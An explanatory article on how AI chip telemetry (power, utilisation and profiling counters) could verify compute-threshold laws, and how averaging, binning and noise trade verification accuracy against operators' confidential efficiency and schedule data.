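# Coarsening, binning and differential-privacy noise applied to AI chip telemetry

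## What AI chips record and what a verifier needs from it

AI chip telemetry is the data that a chip or its driver software reports about the chip's operation, such as power draw or memory use. Data-centre staff collect it routinely, mostly to find hardware that is idle or failing. AI governance researchers have proposed that a regulator or a treaty partner could also use these records to work out how large a training run was, without taking the developer's word for it. But records good enough for that purpose can also expose how a developer builds its models and how efficiently it trains them.

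A *counter* is one reading within the telemetry, either a momentary value (power draw in watts) or a running total (energy used so far). The *operator* runs the chips, and the telemetry may expose its secrets. The *verifier* receives the telemetry to check compliance with a rule.

### Training, inference and compute thresholds

An accelerator is a chip that performs many simple arithmetic operations at once. Most accelerators in AI data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games, and NVIDIA is their leading designer. Accelerators suit neural networks because most of a neural network's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits easily into parallel pieces. Developers connect accelerators into clusters with high-speed links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)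 gives more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips as an example of the scale at the frontier.

Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The cluster runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference uses the trained model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its weights. A large training run uses thousands of chips together on one job, whereas inference consists of many small jobs that separate groups of chips can handle.

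The scale of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Chips can store these numbers at different precisions, commonly 32, 16 or 8 bits each, and they work faster with fewer bits.

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies when training uses more than a fixed amount of computation. Three US states have set one at 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's statute, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California's law has applied since January 1, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same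 definition, and so does the Illinois law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier federal rule, Executive Order 14110, required developers to report training runs above the same figure until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

If each accelerator in a cluster of 100,000 completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second (a round figure for illustration), the cluster completes 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

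Lawmakers chose compute partly because it is an easy way to sort developers. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, and it requires chips, which, unlike data or algorithms, nobody can copy and send abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even a perfectly verified limit on operations needs a separate analysis of whether it addresses the policy concern.

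The count in the Californian law includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a verifier needs to add up operations from periods that may be months apart. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which looks like inference on the chip, before the developer's software scores them and updates the weights. The law also counts operations regardless of precision, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 32-bit one.

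SB 53 mainly requires developers to write a safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports, and does not require chip records. It directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider how far outsiders can verify which developers they cover. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois goes further by requiring independent third-party safety audits. The think tank Brookings reports that critics worry companies will keep their training runs just below 10^26 operations. A small error in the measured total could then change whether a developer is covered.

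### What the chips report

NVIDIA's chips report their basic state through a software library called the NVIDIA Management Library, or NVML. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the relevant chapter of its manual, lists well over a hundred functions. The ones that matter here are these:

- **Utilisation:** the share of recent time in which the chip was running at least one program, and the share in which its memory controller was busy.
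- **Memory:** how much of the chip's memory is in use, in total and for each running process.
- **Power:** the current draw in milliwatts, which most recent chips report as a one-second average, and a running total of energy since the driver last loaded.
- **Temperature:** the current reading in degrees Celsius.
- **Clocks:** the frequencies at which the arithmetic units and the memory are running.
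- **PCIe traffic:** the rate at which data moves between the chip and its host computer, over a window of 20 milliseconds.

The library also returns a unique serial number for each chip and a list of the processes running on it.

Energy is the clearest running total in this list. How much a running total reveals depends on how often it is read. The difference between two energy readings, divided by the time between them, is the average power over that interval, so a total that the verifier reads every second reveals about as much as the power reading itself.

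Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the documentation of a cluster-management tool, defines NVIDIA's "GPU utilization" as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels (programs running on the GPU) were executing. By this definition, a chip would count as 100 per cent utilised even if a program ran continuously on only a fifth of it. From here on, "utilisation" means the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves, which is a stricter measure.

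Operators who want to know how well their chips are working use a second, more detailed set of counters. *Profiling*, from the manual for NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring software, defines them as follows.

| Profiling counter | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Graphics engine activity | Share of time in which any part of the chip's graphics or compute engines was busy |
| SM activity | Share of time in which the chip's multiprocessors (its repeated processing blocks) had work loaded, averaged over all of them |
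| SM occupancy | How full those blocks were, relative to the most work they can hold at once |
| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units were active |
| FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity | The same share for the general arithmetic units at 64-, 32- and 16-bit precision |
| Memory bandwidth utilisation | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory |
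| NVLink traffic | Bytes per second exchanged over NVIDIA's direct links between chips |
| PCIe traffic | Bytes per second to and from the host computer, averaged over the chosen interval |

From the Hopper generation onward, NVML can provide even finer detail. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists counters that split both ordinary instructions and matrix work by number format.

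The profiling counters are averages over an interval, which is one second by default and a tenth of a second at the shortest. They do not identify which program or instruction produced a value, so some detail is lost before anyone tries to protect the operator. Even so, reading one counter once a second on each of the 100,000 chips in the example above yields about 250 billion readings over the 29 days.

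None of those readings is a count of operations, though tensor activity comes closest. In a load test that NVIDIA documents, an A100 chip showed tensor activity of about 0.93 while it completed roughly 253 trillion 16-bit operations a second. But the counter is a fraction of cycles. To convert it to operations, a verifier has to know the clock speed, the chip's design and the precision of the numbers, and then add up the result over every chip and the whole run. The verifier must therefore infer the quantity in the law from how hard the chips worked and for how long, and how hard they worked is one of the things the operator would like to keep private.

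### What each side wants

A verifier only needs to know whether a run of at least a given size happened, which is a yes-or-no question about one total. A regulator asks this to find developers who owe reports. A treaty partner may hope the answer is no, but needs the same measurement.

The operator has a longer list of facts it wants to hide: the model's architecture (the number and size of the layers and how they connect), the numeric precision of the training, the utilisation it achieves, and its schedule (for example, when runs start, how often they fail and how long each phase lasts). These facts have commercial value. A competitor who learned that a rival trains successfully at 8-bit precision, or gets a third more useful work from the same chips, would know that a cheaper method exists and roughly how much it saves.

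Several counters give direct evidence about items on that list. The activity counters for each number format help indicate precision, and tensor activity helps indicate utilisation. Time-stamped power readings trace the schedule. Architecture is less exposed, though traffic between chips gives hints because it depends on how the developer has divided the model among them. O'Gara and colleagues propose using this kind of evidence to recognise frontier training, namely many accelerators, steady throughput near the peak, and communication patterns that correspond to particular ways of dividing the work. A verifier may therefore have an honest reason to ask for fine detail, because it helps distinguish training from other workloads.

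The state laws already protect the operator's interest, but crudely. Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes if it describes and justifies the redaction as far as it can and keeps the full version for five years. Redaction works for written documents, but a verifier can't add up power readings that have been blacked out.

Each party could also misbehave. A verifier could accept telemetry to check a threshold and then mine it for secrets. The risk is clearest when the verifier is a rival state with its own AI developers, but a regulator could also leak the records or have them stolen. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

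An operator could misreport what its chips are doing. O'Gara and colleagues describe operators who tamper with the meters, spread a run over several data centres so that no verifier sees the whole, or add irrelevant computation to disguise the work. An operator could also use cruder methods, such as pausing the profiling counters with a command in NVIDIA's monitoring software, which makes them return blanks, or reloading the driver, which restarts the energy total. Both commands have ordinary uses, so a gap in the record is by itself only weak evidence of misreporting.

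Any method that blurs the telemetry to limit what a prying verifier can learn also helps a dishonest operator hide some activity. The useful question is how much activity the operator could hide.

### What the 2025 proposals ask of the chips

In a 2025 RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues consider how states could verify agreements that cover thousands of AI chips in use for several months. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. In the on-chip layer, built-in security features ensure that the chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. Two other layers use outside devices to tap the network or measure physical quantities such as power, and the remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The power-measuring layer would check that an operator's declared computing adds up to the total that the sensors imply. This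 requires a model of how much utilisation a given workload ought to reach, which they list among the unsolved research problems.

O'Gara and colleagues describe the reporting step, which they call compute accounting, more concretely. A meter on the chip, ideally inside a secure enclave (a part of the chip that the operator's software cannot alter), would track clock cycles or some other sign of computational activity. The chip would sign each measurement with its own private cryptographic key. A verifier who already had the matching public key could then confirm that the measurement came from that chip.

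Both reports treat privacy as a requirement. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access, and they expect confidential analysis of the logs to provide it. That definition fits the theft of a model better than the slow leak of an efficiency figure through a power record. O'Gara and colleagues state that any mechanism must prevent leakage of intellectual property, and they call for guardrails on who may see the information and act on it. Their description of compute accounting does not specify how often the meter should report or to how many digits. Signing a reading shows where it came from but does not reduce what it reveals.

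Makers of operating systems and other software have faced a similar problem with customers' usage data, and three of their methods could in principle work for chip telemetry. Temporal aggregation replaces many readings with their average or sum over a longer period, for instance one power figure a day instead of 86,400. Binning reports only the range in which a value falls, such as 600 to 700 watts. The third method adds enough random noise to a value before release to satisfy differential privacy, which guarantees that any two records defined as neighbours would produce a given report with almost equal probability.

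## Why training scale and efficiency are hard to separate

Averaging, binning and noise all alter a number before the operator shares it, so the operator and the verifier must first agree on which number to share. Total operations is the obvious choice for a threshold law, but calculating it uses several of the facts the operator wants to keep private.

### Counting from the chips and from the model

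A verifier can calculate training scale from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *T* × *P* × *U*

*C* is the total number of operations, *N* is the number of chips and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. *P* is the peak speed of one chip at a given precision, in operations a second, as stated by its maker. *U* is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed the chips achieve. In practice it falls well short of 1, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) suggests 30 per cent as a reasonable assumption when the true figure is missing. The speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second in the earlier example is about 40 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak.

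Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run gives the *chip-hours*. A thousand chips running for a day use 24,000.

A developer can reach the same total from the model instead:

*C* ≈ 6 × *A* × *D*

*D* is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a language model processes. *A* is the number of active parameters, the model weights used for each token. In many recent models, each token passes through only some of the model's blocks, so *A* is smaller than the total number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

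The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each active weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, it calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights, in order to adjust them, and on each layer's inputs, in order to pass the correction to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains, so together they add four more.

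This formula is approximate. It omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also omits recomputation, in which the chips save memory by repeating part of the forward pass instead of storing its results. Repeating all of it would take the total to eight operations per parameter per token, a third more than the formula gives. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which has a threshold of 10^25 operations, describe how to estimate the total from the formula or from chip usage, and they let developers leave recomputation out. A verifier who measures the total from the chips could therefore get a higher number than the developer, even if both are honest.

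Because both formulas describe the same run, their right-hand sides must be roughly equal:

*N* × *T* × *P* × *U* ≈ 6 × *A* × *D*

Chip makers publish *P*, so the operator has four facts left to protect: chip-hours, utilisation, active parameters and tokens. Any three determine the fourth.

### Releasing the total alone

DeepSeek-V3 is two years old, but its developer published enough to check the arithmetic. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. It used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The second formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.29 × 10^24 operations.

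If DeepSeek had released only the total number of training operations, readers could divide it by 6 to get the product of parameters and tokens, but many pairs of numbers have that product. The model could have had 37 billion active parameters and been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or had twice as many parameters and been trained on half as many tokens.

An outsider could go further by guessing the ratio of tokens to active parameters. If that ratio is *r*, then *A* is the square root of *C* / (6*r*). A guess of 60 tokens per parameter would give about 96 billion active parameters, and a guess of 120 would give 68 billion. Both estimates are far too high because DeepSeek used 400 tokens per parameter. The square root makes the estimate less sensitive to a bad guess, but a developer's departures from common practice, which competitors most want to find, are still fairly well hidden.

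### Releasing chip-hours alone

Chip-hours give the verifier an upper bound. No run can achieve a utilisation above 1, so *C* cannot exceed *N* × *T* × *P*.

In some cases this is all a verifier needs. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters made by further training an existing open model. The final run took three weeks on at most 368 NVIDIA B200 chips, or at most about 185,000 chip-hours. The table compares this bound with the one for DeepSeek-V3.

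| Run | Chip-hours | Upper bound at 16-bit speed | Upper bound at 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson, final run | 185,000 at most | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 2.66 million | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

Both runs are clearly below 10^26, and a verifier could establish this without learning anything about either developer's efficiency. The European threshold of 10^25 is harder to check. A cautious verifier has to assume the fastest number format the chip supports, and at 8-bit speed the upper bound for DeepSeek-V3 is nearly twice the threshold, although the real total was only a third of it. The bound for the Thomson Reuters run would stay below the threshold even at the B200's 4-bit speed, which is double its 8-bit speed. But that bound covers only the work Thomson Reuters did itself. The Commission's guidelines also count the training behind any weights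 a developer starts from, so a full total would have to include the original model's training.

Chip-hours can rule out that a training run reached 10^26 operations, but they can't prove that it did. A run on H100s needs at least 14 million chip-hours to reach that total, even at 8-bit peak speed. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, it would need about 81 million. Between those two figures, whether a run reached 10^26 operations depends on utilisation. The earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 29 days is in this range, at about 69 million chip-hours.

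### Releasing both

With both figures, utilisation follows by division:

*U* = *C* / (*N* × *T* × *P*)

DeepSeek-V3 used 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing its 3.29 × 10^24 operations by that gives 343 trillion operations a second for each chip. The H800's 16-bit peak is about 989 trillion, so utilisation was about 35 per cent.

That percentage depends on the choice of peak. DeepSeek trained in mixed precision, with much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format and the rest in more precise ones, and the H800 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The run achieved 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak but 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. The fairest figure lies between these and is 35 per cent × (1 − *f*/2), where *f* is the share of operations that used 8 bits. If *f* was nine-tenths, utilisation was 19 per cent.

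A competitor who doesn't know the precision can't be sure of the utilisation, but the figure of 343 trillion operations a second doesn't depend on precision. That figure is arguably more valuable, because it shows how much training DeepSeek got from each hour of chip time. Hiding both totals would not be enough to protect it, because the technical report also gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and anyone who knows the number of active parameters can calculate the same figure from that rate.

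Uncertainty about total training compute makes utilisation uncertain too. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. If DeepSeek had reported exact chip-hours and a total with that margin, an outsider could have narrowed its 16-bit utilisation only to between 24 and 45 per cent. Deliberately adding noise to the total would also obscure utilisation, but it would make the verifier's results less accurate.

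A verifier with detailed telemetry can estimate utilisation directly, without doing the division. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) derives an estimate from tensor activity and clock speed, with no access to the model or the training software. The method was designed to help companies find waste in their own clusters, but a verifier who used these counters to calculate an operator's total would learn the utilisation first. The verifier can learn the total without seeing how efficiently the chips worked only if something on the operator's side, such as a secure part of the chip, calculates the total and releases only that.

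### What outsiders already know

The total would be fairly safe to release if outsiders didn't already know a good deal about chip-hours. The research group Epoch AI estimates the computing power that each major developer uses, including rented chips, and explains its method in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

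A site's electricity supply gives a second estimate of how many chips it holds. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site that draws 140 megawatts can power about 100,000 of them. Sites this large are hard to hide, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* tracks the capacity of the largest, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Cost figures are often chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price. DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure by pricing all its chip-hours, including those from later stages of training, at $2 each, so anyone could divide by $2 to recover the total chip-hours.

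A developer that publishes a model's weights reveals its number of active parameters, and outsiders can then calculate the number of training tokens if they know the total training compute. For closed models, outsiders estimate active parameters from prices, since a model with more of them costs more to run. The LessWrong forum post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* guesses 650 billion active parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and finds that the resulting profit margins look plausible.

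How much this matters depends on how well outsiders can estimate the chip-hours of a single run. That is much harder than estimating a company's whole fleet, because developers divide their chips between training, research and serving customers. If outsiders knew a run's chip-hours only to within a factor of two, an exact total would place a true utilisation of 35 per cent between 17 and 70 per cent, which is hardly better than assuming 30 per cent from the start. If they knew the chip-hours to within 10 per cent, the range would shrink to between 32 and 39 per cent.

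Developers are also narrowing this gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, which are useful to the public but also help an outsider estimate the size of a training run from the size of a fleet. Utilisation figures are still scarce. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed what drives the growth of training compute.

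### The total as a secret

Some developers want to hide their total training compute even from people who could never work out their utilisation. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He added that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic had made a narrower correction in March 2025, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

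Developers usually keep these totals secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the disclosure put the company at a competitive disadvantage but thought it was worthwhile, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Disclosing a model's total training compute can reveal the developer's efficiency, because anyone can test the model once it is released. Together, the total and the test results show how much capability the developer gets from each operation. This algorithmic efficiency comes from better data and training methods and doesn't depend on how busy the chips are. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, relays Kaplan's explanation that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than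 its competitors, though it can't see their figures. For a company in that position, a low total is evidence of good methods, and blurring the chip-hours wouldn't hide that evidence.

Even an upper bound on unnamed models can change outsiders' estimates. Before Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the company trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations and 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives about 650 billion active parameters under the square-root formula. Commenting afterwards on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Nesov tried a quarter of the operations and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 450 billion. Nesov also changed the assumed training precision from 8 to 16 bits, halved the estimated number of chips and lowered the assumed utilisation when the models serve customers.

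The disclosure ruled out one plausible picture of Anthropic's models but did not reveal their actual architecture. Nesov had to change several guesses at once to fit a single new fact, and other combinations would fit it too. The old picture had agreed well with Anthropic's prices, so the bound on the total exposed an error that the prices had not revealed.

### The figure each rule needs

When a threshold is set in operations, the figure an operator should report depends on the size of the run. If the chips could not have reached the threshold even at peak speed, the operator should report chip-hours and keep the total number of operations private. The verifier can then conclude that the run was below the threshold without learning the operator's utilisation or algorithmic efficiency. Fewer runs would qualify if lawmakers adopted the threshold of 10^25 operations that Anthropic has proposed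 since June 2026, because 1.4 million H100-hours could be enough to cross it.

For larger runs, the operator should report the total and withhold the chip-hours, along with anything the verifier could use to reconstruct them, such as the number of chips and the run's dates, cost and energy use. Energy use is easy to overlook, but dividing it by a chip's typical power gives chip-hours.

The total also depends on which operations count as training, which can't be determined from chip data alone. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and argues that the later stages now matter much more. The Commission's guidelines count the operations a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. If a model generates 100 samples and trains on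 the best 10, counting the generation as well as the training makes the total more than four times as large, because generation takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six. The guidelines exclude operations used to test a model, but testing also involves generating text and could look much the same in the telemetry. The operator therefore has to declare what its chips were doing, and the verifier has to find a way to check that declaration.

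Chip-hours are the natural measure for a rule about how a company divides its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the GPU-hours of every workload and publish the share that goes to each activity. In its example, slowing AI development means cutting the share for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent. A verifier can check that rule without knowing the number of operations in any one run.

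Some rules can't be checked with either a total or a count of hours. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considers rules on the training data or on the proportion of training that uses reinforcement learning, and proposes checking them with stored snapshots of the model's weights and a record of the training process.

An operator subject to two reporting rules could still reveal its utilisation through two separate reports. Suppose DeepSeek had told one regulator that its training run took 3.29 × 10^24 operations, and told another that all its training that quarter took 4 million chip-hours. The run can't have used more than those 4 million hours, so the regulators could combine the reports and conclude that its 16-bit utilisation was at least 23 per cent. This lower bound would fall as the second report included more unrelated work.

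## Averaging readings over time

Once the operator and the verifier agree on which figure to share, they have to decide how often the operator reports it. Temporal aggregation means choosing a longer interval between reports. For energy, this takes no processing, because the verifier can read the chip's running total less often.

### How an average removes a cycle

Power draw rises and falls with each training step, because the chips use more power while calculating than while exchanging results and waiting for each other. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) model this cycle at a frequency near 1 hertz (once a second), because electricity grid monitoring had linked AI data centres to oscillations at about that rate. The operator has a reason to hide the cycle, because its period is the length of a training step, and anyone who knows that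 length and the number of tokens in a step can calculate how fast the run processes tokens.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe the effect of averaging with a standard formula. An average over *τ* seconds reduces the height of a cycle with frequency *f* to a fraction *R* of what it was:

*R* = |sin(π*fτ*)| / (π*fτ*)

The highs and lows of each whole cycle in a window cancel. Part of another cycle is usually left over, but it affects the average less as the window gets longer. Since a sine is never larger than 1, *R* is at most 1/(π*fτ*). For a one-second cycle and a one-minute average, that is 1/188, or about 0.5 per cent. A 200-watt swing between calculating and waiting would shrink to a watt or two, and would vanish if the minute held exactly 60 cycles.

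Averaging does not change the total energy. Energy is average power multiplied by time, so a day's 1,440 one-minute averages add up to exactly the same energy as its 86,400 one-second averages. In the formula, a constant level has a frequency of zero, where *R* is 1.

Unlike averaging, keeping one reading a minute and discarding the rest would leave the full highs and lows of the cycle visible in the remaining readings, and the verifier could only estimate the total from them. Sparse readings can also make a fast cycle look like a slow one. For example, a cycle that repeats 0.9 times a second, read once a second, looks like one that repeats every ten seconds.

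### Keeping the total accurate

The operator's side has to convert the readings into operations before averaging them, because averaging first can give the wrong result. Suppose a chip's matrix units are active for 90 per cent of clock cycles during half of a minute, at a clock speed of 1.4 gigahertz, and for 10 per cent during the other half, at 1.9 gigahertz. Multiplying activity by clock speed in each half and then averaging gives 0.725 billion active cycles a second. Averaging the two counters separately and then multiplying gives 0.825 billion, which is 14 per cent too high.

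Reporting periods also have to fit the run. A 29-day run can touch 30 calendar days, so daily totals could include up to a day of other work, or about 3 per cent. With weekly totals, it could touch six weeks, and the excess could reach 13 days, or 45 per cent. The operator could avoid this by reporting a single total from the run's first step to its last, without the dates, which would help the verifier work out chip-hours.

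Even an exact energy total leaves the number of operations uncertain, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies and its voltage. In a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured these effects on NVIDIA's A100 and calculated how much undeclared work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, this was 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the undeclared work might use a faster format. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work, it fell to 5.9 per cent. Their calculation uses only the total energy, so a single reading covering the whole period gives the same result as many shorter ones.

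### What remains after averaging

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds for training steps of language models on H100s, and cites measured power swings that repeat every one second to every few tens of seconds. If a step takes ten seconds, up to 5 per cent of the swing remains after one-minute averaging. To get that back down to 0.5 per cent, the operator would need ten-minute averages, because the window has to be about 60 times as long as the cycle.

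Adding up the readings of many chips is no substitute for a longer window, because chips in a training run work in step and their fluctuations cancel less than independent ones would. The combined fluctuation of 10,000 independent machines would be only about 100 times that of one machine. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes thousands of GPUs raising and lowering their power together, either with the phases of a training step or because they are all waiting for a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which a run can resume after a failure.

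The table gives the most that can remain of cycles of different lengths. The half-hourly pause is only an illustration.

| Length of cycle | Possible cause | Remains after one-minute averaging | Remains after one-hour averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Training step | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| About 10 seconds | Slow training step | 5% | 0.1% |
| About 30 minutes | Pause to save a checkpoint | Nearly all | 16% |
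| About 1 day | Changes in temperature | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Kimpson and colleagues cite a daily cycle in which training speed shifts by 1 to 2 per cent as the temperature changes. They also describe overheating chips and congested network links that slow a run by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. One-minute averages would show the longer of these slowdowns clearly.

If a run fails and the chips sit nearly idle for ten minutes, one-minute averages show ten low values in a row, while an hourly average falls by up to 17 per cent and a daily one by up to 0.7 per cent. An hourly record would therefore still show roughly when a run started, how often it failed and how long each repair took. Moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning tends to lower the power draw, because generating answers takes less power. This change lasts longer than a failure, so it could be visible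 even in weekly averages. The operator would have to report one total for the whole run to hide the run's schedule completely.

Averaging also can't hide utilisation, because utilisation is itself an average. If an operator reports the daily mean of tensor activity multiplied by clock speed, the verifier can estimate the run's efficiency about as well as it could from readings taken every second. Mean memory use still hints at the model's size, because the weights take up roughly the same amount of memory from one minute to the next. The operator can protect these facts only by withholding the counters or by altering the averages, for instance by binning them.

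### Detecting training from a site's power supply

The operator would like to hide the training cycle, but it is good evidence of training. Kimpson and colleagues tested how fast a power meter must be for a verifier to use that evidence. Power records from whole data centres are proprietary, so they simulated the records, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and one of their own for inference. In each simulated site, one main job took 90 per cent of the peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was either training or inference, and the detector had to use five minutes of readings to decide which.

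A training cycle is hard to follow because its frequency drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one faltering component slows the whole run. The detector therefore cuts the record into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece. It then searches for the best path through the frequencies from piece to piece, favouring strong frequencies and penalising sudden jumps. Researchers developed this technique to track faint signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data. Inference also makes power fluctuate, but over a wide range of frequencies, so no single path stays strong for long.

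Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm's false-alarm rate to 1 per cent of inference records, then varied the meter.

| Meter | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly all |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |

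The drop between half-second and one-second averages follows from the formula. The simulated runs cycled at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz, and a one-second average removes a 1-hertz cycle completely. It leaves 64 per cent of the swing at 0.5 hertz, which probably explains why the detector still caught about a third of the runs. One-minute averages would reduce the five-minute record to five numbers.

Most recent NVIDIA chips report power as one-second averages, which would already miss much of the training cycle even if the operator did nothing to protect it.

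Watching for longer helps a verifier only if some of the signal remains. With the fast meter, Kimpson and colleagues combined five-minute results over a day. Some runs with deliberately irregular steps set off the alarm in only 8 to 20 per cent of windows, but that was far enough above the false-alarm rate for the combined test to catch all of them within six hours. A verifier with one-second averages might catch slow-stepping runs in the same way, but a run whose cycle stayed at exactly 1 hertz would leave no signal to combine.

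These results come from a model whose inference half has not been compared with measured data. The detector picks up any regular cycle, whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batches of inference can repeat in a similar way, and that an A100's power controller produces a slow cycle too. The signal is also much weaker on a single chip, which has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4 per cent.

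### A long window of fast readings

A verifier that reads more counters can read them less often. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine counters from NVIDIA's management library once a second, including utilisation, memory use and power. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other programs such as video rendering, on nine models of GPU in groups of up to eight chips. Their classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. However, it recognised only 43 to 87 per cent of the most difficult disguised workloads, which were of kinds it had not seen before.

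This is consistent with the simulation, in which one reading a second was too slow. Kimpson and colleagues had a single power meter for a whole site, whereas Rahman and Tajdari had nine readings from each chip. Their classifier could use signs of training that don't depend on catching a one-second cycle, such as how memory fills up in the first half-minute.

Rahman and Tajdari also varied the length of the classifier's window from 5 to 120 seconds, and accuracy stayed between about 98 and 99 per cent. The readings inside each window were still one second apart, so this result does not show that two-minute averages are as informative as five-second ones. A 60-second window contained 540 readings, from which they calculated 166 features, including each counter's spread, its percentiles and how closely power resembled its own value a few seconds earlier. Averaging each counter over that minute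 would leave only nine numbers.

One-minute averages would remove nearly all the information that the classifier Rahman and Tajdari propose for real use relies on to separate training from inference. The classifier works in two stages. The first uses every feature to determine whether a program is AI at all. The second separates training from inference using only the shape and repetition of the readings within the window. Rahman and Tajdari exclude average levels from this stage so that it doesn't come to depend on a particular chip or size of model.

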